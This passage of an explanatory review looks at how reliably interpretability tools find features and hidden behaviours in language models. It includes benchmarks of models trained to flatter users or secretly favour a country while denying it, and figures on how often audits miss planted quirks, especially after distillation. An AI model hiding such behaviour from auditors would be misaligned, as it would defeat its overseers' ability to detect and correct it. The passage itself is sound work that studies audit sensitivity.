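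The team checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories, such as chemical elements and animals. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, while rare ones often had none. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when it appeared in the training text slightly less often than once per *N* words or word-pieces, where *N* is the number of features in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million features in use. A concept that appears once in a billion words or word-pieces would need a dictionary with roughly a billion to have the same chance.

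The sensitivity of such a search therefore varies by concept. It is high for bridges in San Francisco and low for obscure boroughs, so researchers who find no feature for something rare have probably learned little. The model could also hold the information without a dedicated feature. For example, it might represent a city by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

With artificial data, researchers can count the misses exactly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created activity by adding together a few patterns at a time from a known set of 3,200, some common and some very rare. They then trained four leading types of sparse autoencoder on it. The best recovered 43 per cent of the patterns and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, and nearly all the patterns they recovered were common ones. Yet all four accounted for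 71 per cent of the variation in the activity, which many researchers would have taken as a sign of success.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 known features, including some that tend to occur together and some that are special cases of others. They measured how well each autoencoder unit detected its best-matching feature using F1, which combines the share of the feature's occurrences that the unit detected with the share of its detections that were correct. The best autoencoder scored about 0.88, and probes scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

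The 0.88 leaves out at least three-quarters of the known features, because the autoencoders had only 4,096 units and those features had no unit of their own. The chance of finding a feature chosen at random would be much lower, so the 0.88 should not be read as a sensitivity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the autoencoders narrow on purpose, because real ones probably also have fewer units than the model has features. The probes did better, which suggests that a researcher who knows which feature she is looking for should train a probe for it rather than rely on an autoencoder to have a unit for it. But the probes had an easy task here, because every feature was linear by design.

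### Planted rules and hidden behaviours

Other benchmarks plant something in a real language model and measure how often investigators find it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. A rule might depend on a car's price and colour but ignore the other eight facts in the description. An AI investigator had to work out the rule from ten decisions and the output of one interpretability tool.

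When the rule used four of the ten facts and the model gave no explanation, the investigator's F1 for naming the right facts was 34 per cent with no tool, 38 per cent with a sparse autoencoder, and 57 per cent with the best tool, which traces how strongly each part of the input affects the answer. In a separate check, the autoencoder's signals separated relevant facts from irrelevant ones no better than chance. Zhong and colleagues found that several of the weaker tools mostly detected which facts were in the description rather than which ones the model was using, so a search can find information about price and still miss the rule.

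*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI investigator can identify hidden behaviours in 56 models, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. Each model has one such behaviour and was also trained not to admit it. With ten guesses per run, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent when it had the best extra tool. That tool has the model continue many pieces of raw text, without examining its internals. Because every model had a hidden behaviour, these results can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

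How a quirk is planted matters a great deal. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that all the models with a given quirk displayed it about equally often. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

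The oracles revealed the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers trained fresh "student" models to imitate the outputs of the quirky ones, the rate fell to 16.3 per cent, and to 5.6 per cent for students whose original had learned its quirk from pairs of better and worse answers. With a prior of 0.5 and no false alarms, a null result from the same tool would leave a 37 per cent probability that the quirk was present in an original model, 46 per cent in a student, and 49 per cent in a student of a model trained on such pairs. An outside investigator might not know which of these training histories applied.

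### False alarms

The false-alarm rate affects the conclusion from a null result much less than sensitivity does. With a prior of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.8, raising the false-alarm rate from 0 to 0.3 moves the final probability that the network has the capacity only from 0.17 to 0.22. The false-alarm rate matters far more when a search finds something and someone announces a reversal.

It is also harder to measure than it looks. The method that limits false discoveries among autoencoder features to 10 per cent controls the share of *reported* features that are false, whereas Bayes' rule needs the share of *absent* ones that the search reports. If 13 of 129 reported features were false and the search had examined 900 features with no real link to the property, the false-alarm rate would be 13/900, or about 1.4 per cent. (The 900 is invented.)

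It doesn't help much, either, that a discovered feature is easy to understand. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders with some components kept random or nearly random, so that those components could learn little. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard measure of feature interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones.

The usual scores for circuits have a related weakness. Researchers typically judge a proposed circuit by replacing the activity in the rest of the network and checking that the model's output stays the same. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size that automated methods had proposed for four tasks. In 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score did worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. They found the same kind of error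 in networks with known mechanisms. The replacement seems to be part of the cause, because it gives the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. When they restored some of the original activity in 100 selected cases, the ranking reversed in 96.

### From planted to natural capacities

There are good reasons to suspect that planted contents are often easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on one narrow subject leaves marks that show up even when the model processes unrelated text. According to the study, these marks are artificially strong compared with those from realistic training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, so results on the damaged model may not generalise.

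In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code that picks random numbers. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although its results could be larger than "max". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

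They gathered many such cases and asked an AI predictor whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Access to activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes internal activity in words did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped investigators find planted behaviours.

That result is worrying for anyone who relies on planted tests, but the comparison is imperfect. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from uncovering a hidden behaviour, and the predictor could already read the whole conversation. A causal search might also have done better, but Karvonen and colleagues barred the predictor from altering the model's activity because that would have come close to running the experiment itself.

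Some natural capacities may be easier to find than planted ones. Researchers have many more chances to detect a capacity that a model uses constantly, as Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, than a quirk that appears only in conversations about food. The safest course is to plant the capacity in several ways, in a model as similar as possible to the one in question, and to report the lowest sensitivity along with the average. If a search finds 80 per cent of capacities planted one way and 30 per cent planted another, then with a prior of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the probability that the capacity is present after a null result is between 18 and 44 per cent. If natural capacities are harder to find than any of the planted ones, the probability is above 44 per cent.
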